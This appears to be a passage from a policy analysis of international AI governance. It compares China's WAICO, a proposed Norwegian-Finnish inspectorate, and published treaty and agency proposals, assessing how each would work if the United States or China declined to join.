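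Under Article 3, WAICO is to match countries that need AI with suppliers, train people, encourage open-source software and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the functions Magliveras describes includes inspecting a data centre, testing a model against its developer's wishes or ordering a member to do anything. He thinks WAICO could adopt binding principles without a further treaty, but someone would still have to check compliance. WAICO is therefore not an executive body, and it competes with the proposed Norwegian-Finnish institution mainly for members, money and influence over standards.

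### China's case for WAICO and the critics' case

Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries that want a larger share of AI's benefits. In support, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes Guterres as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

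AI computing power is unequally distributed. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. In the written consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI, governments put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO's priorities are closer to what those governments asked for than an inspectorate's would be.

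WAICO also has no political test for membership. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each one by subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety from its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. Among the others open to all states, only UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (+1) and China's 2023 initiative (+1.5) scored above zero.

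The scores depend on the researchers' reading of official statements, and most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wrote before the signing and gave WAICO one point out of five for formal organisation. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, so by their test it would score at least three.

Critics doubt that an organisation China proposed, hosts and promotes will treat its members as equals. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links WAICO to Beijing's wish to set the rules for AI as Chinese models catch up with American ones. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, notes that most members have limited technical capacity and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The voting rule gives China no formal veto, but a government that relies on China for models and training may not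 want to vote against it.

CEIAS, a Central European think tank, suggests that WAICO may do more to give China additional partners and dependable support at the UN than to shape the principles of AI governance. It also sees why states would join. After the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, China may look like the steadier supplier. Both sides' claims are still mostly predictions. A Council vote that went against China, or a project that let members choose between Chinese and other suppliers, would be stronger evidence.

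### Pressure to choose a side

In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth. The State Department later drafted a letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) notes that the undated draft named neither China nor WAICO. Washington had not sent the letter by mid-August.

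Kazakhstan shows why such a demand would be awkward. It signed the WAICO agreement, joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and endorsed the Norway-Finland call in September. Kenya and South Africa signed both the agreement and the call. These governments can take training from China, chips from American companies and safety standards from a third body without breaking any promise.

Chinese commentators accuse Washington of dividing the world's AI market. The letter, if sent, would put outside pressure on WAICO, which the United States has not joined. China could put similar pressure on an inspectorate it had refused to join, for instance by offering cheap models or computing only to states that also stayed out.

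A new inspectorate would lose more than it gained by demanding that its members leave WAICO. It needs African and Asian members to answer the charge that it is a rich countries' club, and those governments might choose WAICO, which offers training, over a body that sends inspectors.

### Defences, and which ones have been tried

Some of the defences against sanctions and rival organisations already have a record.

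| Defence | Who has tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment channels outside the dollar | France, Germany and Britain, for trade with Iran | One completed transaction before they closed the channel in 2023 |
| Replaceable suppliers | The ICC, with German office software from 2025 | Less dependence on one American company |
| Advance funding | The ICC, which paid staff early in 2025 | A few months' protection |
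| Staff immunities | The ICC, the OPCW and most other international bodies | Protection in member states, none against foreign sanctions |
| Evidence held by a second body | The OPCW, which shares its Syrian findings with a UN office | A record outside the first body's control |
| Rules for members of two organisations | Intelsat | Members could also use other satellite systems, after consultation |

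Keeping money in several currencies offers little protection if all the banks holding it need access to dollars. The ICC budgets in euros, but a euro payment can still fail because the bank fears American penalties. In 2025 the court looked for alternative banks. An AI body should open accounts in at least two member states before it needs them, choose banks with little American business, and ask the members' central banks to guarantee its payroll.

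The European Union's Blocking Statute, a 1996 law, can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions. Several governments and the European Parliament wanted to use it for the ICC, but in 2025 the European Commission did not add Trump's order sanctioning the court to the list of foreign measures it covers. The law's record is discouraging. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies left Iran even though the law forbade them to comply, because losing the American market would have cost them more than a European fine.

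Advance funding gives members time to find another solution. A six-month reserve would be €33 million, based on the earlier estimate of about €66 million a year for 134 AI inspectors. It would also help when members pay late. Its managers should hold it in more than one country so that no single bank or court can freeze it all.

Replacing suppliers would be harder for an AI body than for a court. Judges can write their decisions in almost any software, but testing a frontier model takes advanced chips, and most of those come from American designers. The body could buy its own chips instead of renting them, since a cloud company can cut off a customer overnight while installed chips keep working. It should also check every few months that its tests run on another supplier's equipment. If the United States caused the trouble, China could supply chips, but members would then have to worry about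 depending on Beijing.

The body should keep at least two copies of its inspection records, in different member states and on systems run by different companies. Each copy is another target for spies, so the body should encrypt the files and divide the keys between officials in the two places. The copies should not include model files, because a stolen model could do far more damage than lost notes.

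Immunity clauses should also cover former staff, because a judge or inspector may be targeted years after a decision. Three of the judges sanctioned in 2025 had taken part in a ruling on Afghanistan five years earlier. Members could also promise to maintain a sanctioned official's salary, pension and basic bank account, so that the official's family does not suffer financially for an unpopular finding.

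States that belong to both an inspectorate and WAICO need a rule for conflicts between the two organisations. Intelsat's permanent agreement let its members use a separate system such as Intersputnik, but they had to consult Intelsat first to avoid causing it significant economic harm. An AI charter could likewise let members join other organisations but provide that its inspection duties prevail over any later agreement. If WAICO decided that a national certificate was enough to show a model was safe, a state in both organisations could accept the certificate for WAICO's purposes but would still have to admit the inspectorate's staff.

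The rule should also bar officials who see inspection reports from passing them to any other organisation without the inspected state's consent, and require staff on loan from a government to disclose any role in a competing body. The same duties should apply to members of Pax Silica, since American officials would have as much reason as Chinese ones to want to see another country's data centres.

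## How the published AI proposals fare when the United States or China stays out

Researchers and companies have published several plans for an AI body that could inspect sites or give orders. Most assume that the United States will join, and the most detailed one needs China as well. The proposed responses to a state that refused range from turning away its exports to bombing its data centres.

### A draft agreement led by Washington and Beijing

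In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a fifteen-article draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that an AI far more capable than humans would cause human extinction, and want to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do it safely.

The draft's executive council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others later. It decides by consensus and appoints the director-general of a technical body that tracks chips and checks how their owners use them. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Only council members fund the regular budget, and they can amend the treaty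 without a vote of the other members.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a 15-member council that would share power more widely. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each get a seat, the other ten members would be elected by region, and most decisions would need only a majority.

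The US-China draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Prohibited |

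The upper limit is low. By DeepSeek's own figures, training its V3 model took more than three times as many operations. The drafters prefer a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better software gets more capability out of the same number of operations.

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower training limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so small owners could not easily break the ban. The drafters admit that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be hard to find.

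Members could sell AI chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell non-members the chips or the machines that make them. They would need the technical body's permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including ordinary phone processors. Non-members could still rent AI chips in a member state under monitoring, though the drafters suggest members could ban this too.

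The draft lets members take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, attacking data centres. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified action, but this promise does not bind non-members. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might well treat a strike on it as an act of war. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although lawyers dispute whether that right applies before an attack has begun.

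The draft is weaker when the suspect is one of its two leaders, the United States or China, because a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus and either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by denying the suspected state a vote. As a partial substitute, under the draft both powers would keep using their own intelligence services and would receive everything the technical body learned.

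### Why the drafters want both powers

The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Together, the two could probably bring in nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed.

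Even the detailed provisions of the text depend on both powers joining. If one stayed out, nobody could approve a training run between the two limits in any member state, because approval requires an inspector from each power. The council would consist of a single government, which would make every decision and receive all the other members' declarations. Germany or Japan would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement, whichever power held the seat.

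The rules on leaving may also discourage a hesitant government from joining. A member must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving. A state that never joined would not have to do either, although it would face the same sanctions and possible attacks.

The drafters acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore describe six stages, as one possible path and not a recommendation:

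1. The two powers promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips at home and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
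4. They put the full agreement into effect, with other countries.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on jobs and security.
6. Governments allow its development under joint controls.

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing discussed in autumn 2026 would fit the second stage. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly changes their minds. That has happened in other fields, but a founder can't predict when it will happen. Meanwhile, other governments could do the first stage's chip tracking and verification research without the United States or China, but the second stage's exchange of reports requires both countries.

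### An agency of American allies

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher writing in September 2024, expected China to stay out. He proposed national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project to build frontier models. The agency would set safety standards, check that members met them and help share AI's benefits. He thought it would probably consist of American allies, because the United States and China were too hostile to each other, China objected to American chip controls and Western governments feared Chinese spying.

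The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's standards. Parties to the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to a state whose rules the agency had not approved. Only a few governments would have to take part, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state could not avoid the restrictions for long by stockpiling, because chips soon become outdated. Unlike the existing American controls, the agreement would also specify what China had to do to buy the chips again.

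Belfield warns that denying chips to some states would encourage smuggling and new national chip industries, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent needing others' approval. His plan assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips in a few places. If developers learn to train them with far fewer chips, control over chip exports will matter less.

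In the joint project, the US government would make the main decisions and consult its allies, which would share the cost and get access to the resulting models. Belfield thinks a rival power would fear a surprise attack less from such a project than from a purely American one, because the US government would struggle to get its allies' consent in secret.

In May 2026, OpenAI suggested a body led by the United States that would include China, whose membership Belfield thought unlikely. China's ambassador to the UN has since asked for a framework based on consensus, so Beijing would probably want more than a place in an American-led body.

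### Two plans from 2023 and what followed

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Its auditors would check whether each national regulator met common standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop selling those countries AI chips.

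Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further the same year in *Multinational AGI Consortium*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its members would ban all such work elsewhere. They deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to this.

Governments founded neither body. Several created national testing institutes instead, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link theirs in a network. Trager, Dennis and Belfield then helped write a more modest proposal, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a 30-author briefing on the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. It recommended yearly meetings with a small permanent team and warned against building a large bureaucracy. Countries with advanced AI would form a core group, and leading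 companies could take part, perhaps as observers. An American company could then attend even if its government stayed away, but nobody at the meeting could order an inspection.

Miotti, Alex Amadori and others later proposed in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) that middle powers form a coalition without the United States and China, restrict their AI trade with outsiders and increase the pressure until both powers join. The Norway-Finland call was the closest that governments came to this in 2026, but it sets no penalty for staying out.

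| Proposal | Who must join | Who decides | Who inspects | What happens to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China draft agreement (2025) | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | Both powers, by consensus | A technical body and inspectors from both powers | No AI chips; sanctions; sabotage or attack as a last resort |
| Draft treaty on the book's website | No single state, though five powers have reserved seats | A council of 15, mostly by majority | The agency's secretariat | No AI chips; the same protective actions |
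| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | The main chip suppliers, all American allies or the United States itself | Member governments | National institutes, later the agency's auditors | No large quantities of the best chips |
| Belfield's joint project | The United States, its allies and leading companies | The US government, after consulting the others | The agency could oversee it | No access to the models, but possibly some safety information |
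| OpenAI's idea (2026) | The United States and China | The United States would lead | Not settled | Not settled |
| Certification plan (2023) | Any group with large enough markets | Member governments | National regulators, which the organisation audits | No sales of AI-made goods to members; possibly no chips |
| AGI consortium (2023) | Every state able to build advanced AI | Member governments | Members enforce the ban at home | The ban does not bind them |
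| Middle-power coalition (2025) | Enough middle powers to apply pressure | The coalition's members | Members, at first within the coalition | Trade restrictions that grow over time |

### Who has the computing power, the models and the chips

The more of the technology an absent power controls, the more its absence matters. The shares of computing power below come from the UN scientific panel's figures for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

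| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | About 75% | About 15% | About 10% |
| Frontier models | The leading ones | About seven months behind | Few near the frontier |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, which designs most of them, and several rivals | Huawei and others | A small share |
| Making the most advanced processors | A small share | A growing industry, behind the leaders | Taiwan's TSMC, with around 90% |
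| High-bandwidth memory | One major company | A growing industry | Two major companies, both South Korean |
| The most advanced lithography machines | None | None | ASML in the Netherlands |

The panel's shares leave out smaller sites and could miss secret ones. Epoch AI's wider count of frontier chips gives China at least 5.5%, well below the panel's 15%, but the two counts measure different things, and owners' secrecy affects both. The seven-month gap between models is an assumption in a 2026 study of possible agreements. It is close to the six months used in the US-China text a year earlier.

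### If the United States stays out

If every country except the United States joined, inspectors could visit at most about 25% of the computing power in the panel's count, and 60% of that would be in China. European governments might hesitate to join a body whose largest member was China, and Beijing might ask why it should open its data centres while American ones stayed closed.

If the United States stayed out, inspectors could still count the chips in American-owned data centres on members' territory and test models on sale there. Willing American companies might give them more access if the US government allowed it.

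In theory, members could withhold a great deal from the United States, because American companies depend on Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers. But the United States would keep the chips it already had, which remain useful for several years, and those three governments would probably not boycott the country that protects them.

Taiwan's status would be a problem even if both the United States and China joined. The proposal for a US-China agreement suggests that Taiwan accept AI inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would lack one of its three parties if the United States stayed out, and China, if it were a member, could object to any agreement that treated Taiwan as a state.

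Restrictions on sales are more plausible. Under the certification plan, members would stop importing American goods made with AI, but that ban could eventually cover nearly all American goods as companies use AI in more of their work. A narrower rule against uninspected frontier models would pressure American companies, but members' own businesses would lose access to the leading models if those companies refused inspection.

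If the United States stayed out, the leading laboratories and about three-quarters of the computing power would be outside the body's reach, so it could not control most of the danger. Its inspectors could not examine a model that a company used only inside the United States. A training ban on members would do little to prevent a harm that a single non-member could cause.

American research would also weaken the limits inside member states. The proposed US-China agreement cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of safety, members would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years. The agreement would restrict research to avoid this, but it could not restrict research in the United States if the country stayed out.

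The certification plan would be least affected if the United States stayed out, because national regulators could still apply common standards. The 15-member council needs only ten members present, so it could still meet and vote, but its members would be giving up advanced AI while the United States went on building it. The US-China draft would leave China in sole charge.

If the United States stayed out, Belfield's agency could still write standards, but his chip registry would be hard to set up. He thinks it could start with reports from just six companies, TSMC and five American firms (Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta).

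Belfield also describes a project that American allies could build by themselves, with chips from the Netherlands and East Asia, researchers from Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could help start it. But Belfield expects a leading training site to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and he calls the project a second-best choice because East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. The project could give its members some bargaining power, but it would develop AI rather than inspect it.

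### If China stays out

A body that included every country except China could visit the sites holding about 85% of the computing power in the panel's count. It could also inspect the leading laboratories, track most new chips from the factory and test the best models before release. Almost nine-tenths of the computing power open to its inspectors would be in the United States, so the body would lose most of its work if the United States left.

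Members could deny China the best chips, the machines to make them and large amounts of rented computing power. The United States already does much of this, so the body could add little further penalty. Renewed access to chips would be a stronger incentive, but Washington would have to give up controls that it also uses to hold back a military rival.

China's smaller share of computing power could still support large training runs. If each of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to China worked at the speed assumed earlier for inspections, together they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days and pass the US-China draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ in under 40 minutes. In practice, the chips are spread across many places and mostly do other work. But the drafters are right that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not only on their share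 of the world total.

Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. Members could ban companies from selling services based on these models, but they could not take back copies already downloaded. A safety rule that applied only to models from member states might push some users towards Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

How strict the members could be would depend on their lead. If American models were seven months ahead and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, rules that slowed American progress would shrink that lead.

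| Reduction in the speed of American progress | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70 months |
| 25% | 28 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| 100% (a complete halt) | 7 months |

The table may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down if American developers did. It would be too optimistic if China obtained more chips. In either case, members could carry out testing and improve security for some years without losing their lead, but a complete halt would erase it within months. The American government would probably refuse a halt under those conditions.

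If the United States joined but China stayed out, Belfield's agency and chip agreement would work almost as he planned, because he designed them for this case. The certification plan would also work, since with the United States as a member it could close a much larger market to uncertified countries. A joint project could build models for its members, but it could not be the only such project in the world, as the consortium proposal intended it to be. OpenAI's idea would become an ordinary alliance.

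The US-China draft also fails if China stays out, leaving the United States in sole charge. The draft's rules on non-members would remain, and they would be dangerous because members would be authorising one another to attack data centres in China, whose government would have had no part in setting the limits and no duty to obey them.

### A body without either power

If both the United States and China stayed out, inspectors could visit only about a tenth of the computing power and hardly any of the leading laboratories. A critic could reasonably call such a body worthless, because it would restrain the countries least likely to build a dangerous system without slowing the two that might. It could even do harm if ministers cited it as proof that they had dealt with the problem, or if a certificate led the public to believe that AI in general was under control.

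Supporters can reply that the body would build methods, staff and standards that the two powers might need later. The IAEA's history partly supports this. According to Belfield, its first inspection rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its standard agreement for wider inspections came in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded. The comparison is imperfect because the United States and the Soviet Union were IAEA members throughout.

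Some of the work will take years regardless of who joins. The proposal for a US-China agreement cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor reliably from a distance. It recommends starting now on that research, on recruiting specialists and on trial inspections using satellite images and other public information. Its support for early preparation carries some weight because it holds that only an agreement with both powers can prevent superintelligence.

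A small body could do much of this with the equipment its members already have. An Nvidia chip works the same in Norway as in Texas, so inspectors could practise counting chips, sealing racks and limiting data links in either place. They could not learn how a frontier laboratory hides or protects its most valuable work unless a company let them in.

Standards are harder to prepare in advance, because Washington or Beijing might reject rules that it had no part in writing, as Moscow rejected the terms of the War Crimes Commission. Either power should accept test results and measured error rates more readily than legal rules, because it could repeat the tests itself. The body should therefore publish its methods and failures in full, and leave the limits on training open for negotiation.

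Time is the main weakness in the supporters' case. The IAEA had more than a decade to develop its inspections, while AI models could become dangerous sooner than that. But a staff of 34 could visit 200 data centres once a year and, at the IAEA's spending per inspector, would cost about €17 million annually. That would be a reasonable price for having trained inspectors ready if a serious accident changed minds in Washington and Beijing, provided that members did not assume the inspectors already protected them.
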